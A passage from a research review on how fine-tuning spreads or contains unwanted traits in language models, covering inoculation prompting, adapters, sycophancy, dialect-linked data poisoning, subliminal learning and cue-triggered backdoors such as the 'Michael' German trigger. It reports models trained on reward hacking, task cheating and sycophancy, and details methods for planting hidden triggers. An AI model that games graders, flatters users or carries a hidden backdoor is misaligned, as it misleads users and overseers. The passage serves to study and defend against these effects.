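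The separation was not perfect. Asking for Spanish during training also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, for reasons the researchers could not explain. In a replication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model inoculated against Spanish gave capitalised English answers 75% of the time when the test prompt included "Be concise", but only 35% without those words. The model inoculated against capitals gave ordinary Spanish answers in 96% and 100% of cases.

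In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples had an instruction asking for Spanish, the model reliably answered in French. Adding an instruction asking for French to only the French examples had the opposite effect. This result is easier to explain than the first because the test questions had no instruction, so the model only had to follow the pattern in the training examples that also had none.

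### From insecure code to unusual tastes

Tan and colleagues also tested inoculation on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained the insecure code, and another contained reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a grading rule without doing the task properly. In the third, the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to eight open questions after fine-tuning on each dataset. The inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the rate of misaligned answers for all three, and it also worked on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

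The models still learned the narrow behaviour. Without the inoculation prompt, they continued to write insecure code and to express unusual tastes much more often than the base model. The instruction mainly prevented the spread to other subjects.

The dataset about tastes most resembles Graham and colleagues' music and economics answers, because nothing in it is harmful. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats such answers as malicious, and that the instruction accounts for the malice. But liking a badly played recorder seems to involve little malice. Perhaps any striking instruction would have worked on this dataset. Tan and colleagues tested alternative instructions mainly on insecure code, so their results do little to rule this out.

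### The instruction has to describe the trait

For the insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared several instructions. One described a model whose code "often has a subtle error of some sort". A placebo used nearly the same wording but said only that users often ask for code. The description of the error and the general prompt about malice each prevented most of the misalignment, but the placebo did not. The effect therefore can't be explained only by the model tying everything it learns to whatever unfamiliar text precedes the training examples, because the placebo would then have worked too.

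Wichers and colleagues found a similar pattern with restaurant reviews. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate how positive a review was, from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this relationship, so a model that had learned to rely on mentions of ambiance would do badly. Telling the model during training that reviews in the ambiance category have higher ratings recovered most of the lost accuracy. Replacing ambiance with food or shoe size in that instruction made it much less effective.

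The instruction also has to describe the specific behaviour it is meant to reduce. In another experiment, Gemma 2B was trained on conversations in which the user proposed a correct solution to an arithmetic problem and the assistant praised and confirmed it. This made the model agree with wrong solutions as well. Instructions to praise the user, added to the training examples, reduced only the praise, while most instructions saying that the solution was correct reduced the agreement.

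The exact wording of an instruction matters as well as its meaning. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Tan and colleagues found that "You are malicious" nearly eliminated misaligned answers, while "You are evil" had much less effect. In their test on a hidden preference for owls, even an instruction to hate owls prevented the preference, which suggests that the word itself mattered more than the request.

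### Less surprise, less change

Tan and colleagues propose that requesting a trait makes it less surprising to the model, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose the base model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.001 after an English question, and 0.95 after an instruction to speak Spanish (both numbers are invented). The instruction lowers the loss on that word from 6.9 to 0.05, so training has almost nothing left to correct about the language. The capital letters are still improbable, so training raises their probability.

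While training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers tracked ten questions with one-word answers, including one about the common word for H2O. When the inoculation prompt asked for Spanish, the log-probability of capitalised English answers such as "WATER" quickly rose to nearly zero, which means a probability close to 1. The log-probability of ordinary Spanish answers such as "Agua" soon stopped rising. The curves confirm that the model learned to capitalise its answers but not to give them in Spanish, though they would look much the same under any explanation of why.

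An experiment with two invented characters tests the explanation more directly. The researchers first trained the model to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers alone, using different system prompts, and tested it as Bob:

| System prompt with the German answers | Earlier training on Alice and Bob | Language used as Bob |
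|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | yes | German |
| "You always speak German." | yes | Spanish |
| "You are Alice." | yes | Spanish |
| "You are Alice." | no | German |

The instruction "You are Alice" stopped German from spreading only when the model already associated Alice with German. This fits the surprise explanation well. The last row isn't a perfect comparison because that model had never learned to associate Bob with Spanish, so it had no existing behavior to preserve.

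A second version gave less consistent results. Alice wrote in capitals, Bob wrote in Spanish, and the later training used capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish. "You are Alice" was much weaker than a direct request for capitals, and the average log-probability of ordinary Spanish answers levelled off at around −5, a probability of about 0.7%. The model had learned both associations in the same training run, so it is unclear why only one of them worked well.

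Wichers and colleagues report another result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that inoculation prompts work by making a trait less surprising. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, on code that passes the visible test by hard-coding its answer. None of their inoculation prompts made the model write such code before this training, yet using the prompts during training still reduced the behaviour afterwards. The idea could still be right, because they only counted how often the behaviour appeared. A prompt might raise the probability of a hard-coded answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, which would greatly reduce the loss without showing up in a few hundred samples.

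### A formula for the effect

Wichers and colleagues also describe the idea with a simple mathematical model. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows a trait when given prompt $C$. The base model is $M_0$, and $M_s$ is the model after training with instruction $s$. The prompt $C_0$ is neutral, and $C_s$ contains the instruction. $T^*$ is the trait level that best fits the training data.

If training continues until the model fits the data, then $T(M_s, C_s) = T^*$. Training has therefore changed the trait by $T^* - T(M_0, C_s)$ when the instruction is present. If a share $k$ of this change carries over to the neutral prompt, then

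$$T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0) = k\,\bigl[T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\bigr].$$

For the bookkeeper references from the start, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base model's praise for a farm upbringing scores 10 out of 100 and the slanted references score 70. With no instruction and $k = 1$, training adds 60 points and the model ends at 70. If the instruction "Show how her upbringing made her reliable" already raises the base model to 60, training adds only 10 points, and the model ends at 20 under a neutral prompt. An instruction that raised the base model to 75 would leave the trained model at 5, below where it started. Wichers and colleagues observed one such overshoot.

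The formula implies that the best inoculation prompt is the one that most strongly brings out the unwanted trait before training. Developers could then compare instructions without a training run for each. The correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait before training and how well it protected against the trait after training was 0.57 for both hard-coded solutions and sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. These figures include some neutral and irrelevant instructions, so part of the correlation may only show that relevant instructions protect better than irrelevant ones.

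To estimate $k$, they trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits at a time, such as playfulness and brevity, and measured eight traits in each trained model. In 32 comparisons, $k$ was consistently close to 1 and a little lower for large changes.

The same equation applies to traits the developer wants to keep. When the data were playful and brief and the training instruction asked for brevity, the model learned almost none of the brevity but nearly all of the playfulness. When the data were empathetic and playful and the instruction asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so asking for playfulness had already produced much of the empathy.

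This could easily matter for bias. Suppose a company wants a model to learn detailed knowledge of tax law from a right-leaning adviser's answers. Attaching a request for right-leaning answers to the training examples would do little harm if the request didn't change how much legal detail the base model gave. If it also made the base model more detailed, the fine-tuned model would learn less of the detail.

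### Prompts that bring the trait back

A model that can show a trait on request usually still does so after inoculation. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour. A trait that returns without a request is more worrying. Tan and colleagues found that the test prompt "You write secure code" could produce broadly misaligned answers from models inoculated with the prompt about malice.

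The educational control has the same weakness. When Tan and colleagues added "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the test prompt, models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the base model gave none. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment*, and also found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt can act as triggers even if they have the opposite meaning. The original control prevented misaligned answers to the standard questions but left some misalignment that those questions could not detect.

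This conditional behaviour doesn't require an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when the test prompt asked for a Python string, and less than 0.4% otherwise.

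This makes one of Graham and colleagues' results less reassuring. Mixing everyday questions into the right-leaning economics data nearly eliminated GPT-4.1's rightward shift on other topics. But their test questions did not imitate the training questions, so some of the shift might return if someone worded a question about crime or the environment like one on an economics exam.

The wording of a prompt poorly predicts whether it will bring a trait back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of harmful advice, each with the prompt about a malicious assistant. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious-assistant prompt. For a range of other prompts, the researchers compared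 the model's internal activity just before it began to answer with the average activity on the inoculated training examples.

| Trait and model | Rank correlation with internal similarity | Rank correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

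Internal similarity was clearly the better predictor of how strongly each prompt brought the trait back, but it may not explain why. A model's internal activity just before it answers already reflects what it is about to write, so the measure may partly detect the returning behaviour itself. It could still help screen many test prompts without generating and grading answers to all of them.

### Leaving the instruction off clean examples

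When every training example contains the instruction, the training data never shows how the model should behave without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) addressed this with stratified inoculation in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They assume a developer can identify a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These examples receive varied prompts that do not request the unwanted trait, such as neutral instructions, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. All other examples receive the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training run.

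They tested six pairs of traits, each with one model. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with the unwanted trait first and the wanted trait second:

| Unwanted / wanted trait | Ordinary training | Instruction on every example | Stratified | Only the clean 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy / self-introduction | 69.2 / 99.5 | 47.1 / 93.6 | 22.9 / 95.4 | 21.7 / 94.0 |
| Capital letters / French | 83.0 / 32.0 | 11.5 / 52.9 | 4.7 / 71.2 | 3.4 / 63.8 |
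| Poetic style / stated confidence | 67.4 / 83.4 | 16.4 / 67.9 | 11.4 / 81.0 | 18.5 / 71.6 |
| Dangerous sports advice / historical context | 81.8 / 84.1 | 58.3 / 76.7 | 22.5 / 83.0 | 35.7 / 40.0 |
| Harmful financial advice / technical terms | 89.9 / 89.6 | 76.7 / 87.9 | 17.4 / 80.1 | 13.0 / 34.2 |
| Dangerous medical advice / conditional guidance | 94.7 / 84.7 | 73.3 / 82.9 | 22.9 / 90.2 | 36.8 / 67.6 |

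Ordinary inoculation worked well against capital letters and poetic style but did little against harmful advice. Stratified inoculation did better against every unwanted trait. It also retained more of the wanted trait in five of the six experiments, although two of those gains were within the margin of error.

The last column shows that, for sycophancy, training only on the clean 5% of the data worked as well as stratified inoculation. Stratified inoculation was more useful when the desired trait took many examples to learn, as with historical context and technical terms.

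It also reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that did not ask for it. Averaged over six families of such prompts, sycophancy fell from 50.7 with ordinary inoculation to 25.3, use of capital letters from 31.1 to 5.2, and harmful financial advice from 79.1 to 28.6. The score for harmful financial advice was still far above the 3.9 scored by a model trained on a full set of clean data.

After ordinary training on the financial data, the rate of broad misalignment was 76.0%. It was 28.5% with the instruction on every example and 12.6% with stratified inoculation, but only a little over a third of the stratified model's answers were coherent enough to count.

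A developer who wants to apply this to political bias would first have to find the clean examples. The unwanted trait spread much more when Dymkiewicz and colleagues put examples of it among the clean ones, but inoculating a clean example by mistake made little difference. GPT-4 was poor at recognising neutral answers in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so a cautious developer might end up with very few clean political examples. Even 1% clean examples could help if the developer repeated them often enough.

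### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

An inoculation prompt can only work if the model responds to it. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often ignore an instruction to be harmful, which may be why ordinary inoculation did so little against dangerous advice. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with a LoRA-style low-rank addition to the weights.

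They first train one addition, $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$, on data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and train a second addition, $\Delta_{\text{task}}$, on the real task data while both are attached. After training, they discard the first:

$$W_0 + \Delta_{\text{bad}} + \Delta_{\text{task}} \;\longrightarrow\; W_0 + \Delta_{\text{task}}.$$

During the task training, the model already shows the unwanted trait because of $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$, so training puts less pressure on $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ to learn it. The data for $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ can come from a different source. In the experiment with dangerous sports advice in French, it came from everyday questions paired with another model's badly misaligned answers.

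One of their nine experiments concerns hate speech against demographic groups, which is closer to social bias than most of the traits above. The training answers were written in capitals, which was the wanted trait, but also contained hateful remarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to write such remarks when instructed to. Inoculation prompting failed to keep it from learning them, but the adapter succeeded. The adapter also worked in an experiment where Llama-3.1-70B learned to write French in a letter-shifting cipher, which it could not have done on instruction.

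Adapters also left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. In three experiments, Riché and colleagues asked each model 48 questions, 40 times each, under several kinds of test prompt. With inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait returned when the test prompt negated the training instruction, had the same sentence structure, or shared its keywords or subject. They found no new triggers with the basic adapter. An automated search in two of these experiments also found none, though direct requests could still produce the trait.

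On average, the basic adapter retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that learn when to weaken the first addition retained more, but they suppressed the unwanted trait less and allowed some unexpected triggers. The averages over all nine experiments have wide confidence intervals, so how much better adapters are overall is uncertain.

### Political bias, and text with a warning

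Most of the evidence for inoculation comes from experiments with languages, capital letters, code and harmful advice. The experiments on hate speech, restaurant reviews, sycophancy and toxic Reddit replies come closer to bias. In the Reddit experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on persuasive but abusive replies. They tried five training instructions that asked for mean or harassing replies, and four of them made the model less abusive at test time. None of these experiments measured whether inoculation stops a political leaning from spreading to other topics, or stops a preference for one group from affecting decisions about salaries and hiring.

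He et al. came close to a political version using partisan tweets, but they predicted partisan reactions, so we can't infer from their results what such a model writes when the prompt doesn't name a side.

The right-leaning economics data of Graham and colleagues would be a good test of the surprise explanation. GPT-4.1 readily writes as a free-market economist when asked, so if the explanation is right, adding that instruction to the training examples would leave training little to change, and the model's views on crime and the environment would stay roughly the same. But this is doubtful, because five training examples changed GPT-4.1's views on other subjects more than the persona prompt did, so the answers seem to convey something that the instruction leaves out. A broader request for right-wing views might therefore work better at preventing changes on other subjects, as the prompt about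 malice did for insecure code.

A warning label works differently from an inoculation prompt because it describes the text without requesting anything. Li and colleagues' label says that a text may contain bias. By the formula of Wichers and colleagues, this label would help only if it made the base model write more biased text, which one could check before any training.

Slocum and colleagues' notices may have failed for a related reason. They warned that a document was meant to spread a falsehood but did not specify the falsehood. If the document recommends baking a cake at 450°F, the model still assigns that number a low probability, and training still raises it. A notice that also stated the false temperature and instructed the model to repeat it would be much closer to an inoculation prompt.

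## Biases tied to a user's traits, a name or a single token

An inoculation prompt can accidentally become a cue that brings an unwanted trait back. In other experiments, researchers choose a cue and train a model to be biased only when the cue appears. The cue can be the user's age, a dialect, a first name or an invented token.

An average over ordinary prompts can easily miss such a bias. Suppose a model gives users called Michael unfair answers 72% of the time and treats everyone else fairly. If one test prompt in 200 contains that name, only 0.36% of all answers are unfair.

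### Siding with young users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user even when the user is wrong. One way to reduce it is to fine-tune the model on prompts in which users give opinions about plainly true or false statements and are right or wrong at random. The user's opinion then doesn't predict the correct answer, so the model has to judge whether the statement is true.

In 2024, researchers reversed this method with GPT-4o mini. Each prompt gave the user's age, gender and location, and their opinion on a simple claim, such as that a line from a film review is positive. In the age version, the training answer always agreed with young users and disagreed with old ones, whether or not they were right. Two other versions used gender and the user's hemisphere instead of age.

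The researchers defined the sycophancy rate as the share of answers that agreed with the user, and truthfulness as the share that were correct. In the hardest test of the age version, young users were always wrong and old users always right, so a truthful model would have agreed with all of the old users and none of the young ones. Training instead moved GPT-4o mini sharply towards agreeing with young users and disagreeing with old ones. The gender version gave similar results. In the location version, the model's agreement with the disfavoured hemisphere hardly changed.

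The researchers suspect that online text contains many prejudices about age and gender but few about hemispheres, so training had less prejudice to bring out. But the location test itself may have been faulty. The researchers had kept only statements that the original model could classify correctly, yet even that model agreed only about half the time with users from the disfavoured hemisphere who were always right.

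Fine-tuning also affected more than the models' responses to the cue. The models became much worse at telling true statements from false ones, and the gender version got only about a third as many right as before. They had apparently learned that truth did not matter for this kind of question.

Users are sometimes right, so agreement alone is a poor measure of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. They found that models respond to who is asking even without a planted bias. Adding a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. An earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised it, even when that persona was not the one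 behind the question. So anyone measuring a planted bias should compare the fine-tuned model with the base model separately for each kind of user.

A model trained to favour some users may also do so only on topics close to those in the training data. In a later experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-14B to agree with users who shared its taste in fruit and disagree with those who did not. When the training set contained equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing examples, the behaviour did not carry over to unrelated subjects.

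### A dialect as the cue

People can also reveal a trait without stating it. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used African American Vernacular English as the cue. They had GPT-4o write questions in this dialect and toxic answers based on ten stereotypes about Black Americans. They mixed these examples with ordinary ones and fine-tuned two small Llama models. They then tested each model on questions in the dialect and on the same questions in Standard American English, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the answers:

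| Toxic examples | Ordinary examples | 1B model, dialect | 1B model, standard | 3B model, dialect | 3B model, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

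This is a real social bias, because the models treat people worse for the way they write. But its size varies so erratically that individual results mean little. With 200 toxic examples among 15,000 ordinary ones, the 1B model's toxicity rose sharply, while the 3B model's was lower than with no toxic examples. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but only some of their results support this.

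They also had GPT-4o look for stereotypes, since a polite answer can still portray someone as lazy. It found them in up to 72% of the 3B model's answers to dialect questions. However, GPT-4o saw the questions as well as the answers, which could have influenced its judgments. For another model, Mistral-7B, it found stereotypes in 36% of answers both after training on four toxic examples and after training on 200. Without a rate for the original Mistral-7B, it is unclear whether the training caused any of these stereotypes.

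A model's opinion can also depend on a cue. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tied slanted opinions to a topic or to trigger words. The model adopted the negative slants, but the positive ones produced little measurable change because the base model's answers already scored as positive.

### A stereotype in one token

Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights that a model uses for everything, which makes a bias hard to locate. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) confined the change to a single new token that stands for an invented country.

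A model represents each token in its input by a list of numbers, and many models use a second list to compute the probability of outputting that token. Islam and colleagues trained only these numbers for the new token and froze everything else. For Llama-3.1-8B, they trained 8,192 numbers and left about 8 billion unchanged. The training data was 500 short paragraphs written by OpenAI's o1, all expressing one stereotype, such as that people from the country are always late. Each paragraph was the answer to a request for a story about a friend from that country.

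This isolates the bias because a prompt without the token passes through the same weights as before. When the token does produce a stereotype, the model must be using parts it already had, but real stereotypes may not depend on the same parts. The token's embedding might simply encode lateness, in which case the parts that respond could be ones that pass on any property of a word.

To locate these parts, Islam and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions for each stereotype. One asks how people from the invented country drive, for example, and the other asks the same about Switzerland. They then examined the model's attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. For each head $h$, they calculated how much it added to the score of the stereotyped answer $y_b$ compared with the neutral answer $y_u$:

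$$\Delta_h = \text{logit}_h(y_b) - \text{logit}_h(y_u).$$

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The researchers switched off the heads with the largest differences by setting their output to zero. They also tried steering, which leaves the heads on and adds a vector pointing from biased text towards unbiased text, like a persona vector with the sign reversed.

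They tested five models on 92 prompts per stereotype, using the names of real countries. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no stereotype) to 3 (highly stereotypical). The averages over the five models are:

| Condition | Stereotype score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1.18 |
| Original model, invented token instead of a real country | 1.61 |
| Prompt against stereotypes | 0.75 |
| Same prompt, heads located without the token switched off | 0.58 |
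| Same prompt, heads located with the token switched off | 0.51 |
| Same prompt, steering | 0.51 |

The removal methods clearly reduced stereotypes, but all of them include the prompt, which accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement. Using the invented token to locate the heads improved results only slightly further, and for Llama-3.1-8B the heads located without the token worked slightly better.

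Another test, on the original models, switched off only heads that one search had found and the other had missed. This lowered the average score from 1.18 to 0.87 when the heads were those found with the token, and to 0.91 when they were those found without it. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 1.03, so about half of the reduction did not depend on which heads were chosen.

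Copying the activity of the selected heads gives the best evidence that they carry the stereotype. Islam and colleagues recorded the activity of 30 heads in Llama-3.2-3B while it processed the invented token, then inserted that activity into the original model while that model answered questions about real countries. This raised the stereotype score from 1.34 to 1.82, close to the 2.00 that the token itself produced.

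The methods also reduced 45 stereotypes absent from the training data. Steering lowered the average score from 0.42 to 0.03, and switching off heads lowered it to 0.08. Islam and colleagues infer that different stereotypes rely on the same mechanisms. However, an existing steering method that uses no invented token also reached 0.03, so this result is little evidence that injecting a bias first helps. Switching off heads lowered the MMLU exam scores of four of the five models by between one and five percentage points, while steering did not lower their scores.

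### Traits hidden in number lists

Any reader would recognise the bias in the stereotyped paragraphs, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. For instance, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl.

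The lists are slightly more probable with the instruction to love owls than without it. One proposed explanation for the transfer is that training the student to make the lists more probable can change it internally as if it had received that instruction, which also affects what it says about animals. The transfer is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the usual setup produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adapters because it peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. When Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), transfer instead fell steadily as the rank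 rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Penalising large weight changes also strengthened transfer, so low-rank adapters are only one of several ways to produce it.

A subliminal trait can become tied to a name by accident. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes students trained on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standard system prompt that identifies the model as Qwen. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. In similar students that had learned to prefer cats or eagles, switching off the adapter at the single token "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

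Whether the bias appears also depends on the question. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers.

A teacher can also pass on a deliberate backdoor. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher that answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students were trained only on the teacher's number lists, along with its probabilities for possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the lists alone. They answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. The rate for female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across students. The cue is a social trait, but answering in French is a harmless stand-in for treating women worse.

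### How clean examples can complete a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) put the cue in the student's training prompts. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was called Michael. They then added 100,000 clean lists, written by the same model for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

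More training does not explain the difference. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many lists from the German-speaking teacher produced at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from this teacher and disappeared when all of them did.

Without the clean lists, every training example combines the German-speaking teacher's slight preferences for certain numbers with both the name Michael and a request to continue a list. The student can learn to associate these preferences with the request rather than the name, and the trait then doesn't appear in conversation. The clean lists contain the same request without the teacher's preferences, so only the name distinguishes the examples that have those preferences. The clean lists provide a contrast between training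 examples, whereas the contrastive prompts of Li and colleagues compare two people within one example.

Clarke and colleagues describe the idea with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Let $t$ be how strongly the student associates German with continuing lists, and $g$ how strongly it associates German with the name. There are $n_p$ lists from the German-speaking teacher and $n_c$ clean ones. If the clean lists match the others in everything except the name and the trait, fitting the model means minimising

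$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + n_c t^2 + a t^2 + c g^2.$$

The first term is small if the request and the name together explain the teacher's lists. The second is small if the request alone does not lead to German. The constants $a$ and $c$ set the penalties for changing the model, and $a$ is much smaller because the request fills most of the prompt while the name is only one word. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $(n_c+a)\,t = c\,g$ and

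$$g = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+n_c)}.$$

With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, a student trained on only the teacher's 5,000 lists has $t = 0.96$ and $g = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean lists changes these values to $t = 0.01$ and $g = 0.76$. It means little that 0.76 is close to the measured 72%, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration. The formula also fails in one case, where Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor without any clean lists once it had at least 50,000 lists from the teacher.

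Other tests support the explanation. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in each of nine settings. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers also eliminated it, so unrelated data did not provide the necessary contrast in this case.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on bird names, pairing 600 requests from Michael with names that have gone out of use since the nineteenth century. A judge model found a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of the trained model's answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9%. The judge was rather lenient, but the persona remained rare for other users. The increase was smaller in a test of harmful behaviour, where examples of cheating on tasks came with an inoculation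 prompt and the clean examples did not. Misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

None of these experiments measures a social bias directly, although a model with a nineteenth-century persona might well express the period's views about women. Clarke and colleagues cite a related experiment that comes closer. Its author used subliminal data to give Qwen3.5-9B a political bias that depended on a cue. The effect did not grow in proportion to the share of biased data, but the author did not test whether adding clean examples strengthened it.

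The dialect experiment offers some evidence about social bias, because its ordinary examples also lack both the dialect and the toxic answers. With 200 toxic examples, increasing the ordinary examples from about 4,000 to 15,000 raised the 1B model's toxicity on dialect questions from 23.8 to 66.1 but lowered the 3B model's from 35.1 to 2.4. These results are too erratic to confirm or rule out a similar effect.

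The regression also suggests a remedy that Clarke and colleagues did not test, which is to add examples that contain the cue without the trait. These have the same effect as a larger $c$. Adding 5,000 ordinary conversations with Michael to the mixture would raise $c$ to 6,500 and lower $g$ from 0.76 to 0.42. For the dialect bias, the equivalent would be polite answers to questions in African American Vernacular English. A developer who does not know the cue could still include good answers to users with many different names, ages and dialects.

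## How far the bias measurements can be trusted

A test can completely miss a bias that is tied to a cue, and it can also register a change that the slant of the training data did not cause. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues collected 2,693 completed questionnaires from four open models and their fine-tuned copies. Both prompt wording and fine-tuning changed the scores, but the researchers concluded that political training text had no distinct effect compared with neutral text. That seems to contradict the experiments in which left-wing and right-wing data moved models in opposite directions.

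### Political topics and political slants

Kamal and colleagues trained each model on eight datasets, a neutral and a political one for each of four tasks. For classification, the neutral set contained film reviews, and the political one contained news articles labelled left, right or centre. A model must recognise every side to label these articles, so the training does not make one side's opinions more probable. The other political sets were news summaries, political question-and-answer sessions, and conversations between American voters and language models. Only the conversations were known to have shifted opinions in one direction, since they had reduced the voters' support for the right.

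| | Kamal and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Graham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1, Gemma-3 12B |
| Political data | texts about politics, with no consistent side | opposite answers to the same questions | opposite economics answers to the same questions |
| Compared with | neutral text for a similar task | the opposite slant | the opposite slant and balanced answers |
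| Tests | two political questionnaires | judge models, Political Compass | judge models, forced choices, questionnaires |
| Result | most copies moved, in no common direction | opposite directions | opposite directions |

Kamal and colleagues varied the subject of the training text, while the other two groups kept the subject fixed and varied the side, so both results can be true. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because Llama-2-7B is about as large as the models Kamal and colleagues used.

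Their conclusion is also stronger than their results support. They counted how often a fine-tuned copy differed significantly from its base model, regardless of direction. Training Llama-3-8B on general conversations moved it 0.77 points on the social axis, and training it on political conversations moved it 1.48 points the other way, but both count equally as significant shifts. In their direct comparisons of neutral and political copies, the social scores differed significantly (p < 0.01) in 12 of the 15 published cases.

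But that doesn't prove that the political content mattered, because they generally trained only one copy per dataset. They trained three copies of each model on scientific summaries, using different random seeds, and judged the copies equivalent, but the published evidence for this covers the quality of the summaries, not the political scores. Even in quality, one Falcon copy scored 0.20 on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, while the other two scored 0.48 and 0.46. Two copies trained on the same data might well differ politically too.

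The evidence supports three conclusions. Fine-tuning on almost any text can change a model's Political Compass score. Political text that doesn't consistently favor one side changes the score in no predictable direction. Fine-tuning copies of the same model on text with opposite slants can still make their scores diverge, and no general effect of fine-tuning explains that difference.

### What a Political Compass score contains

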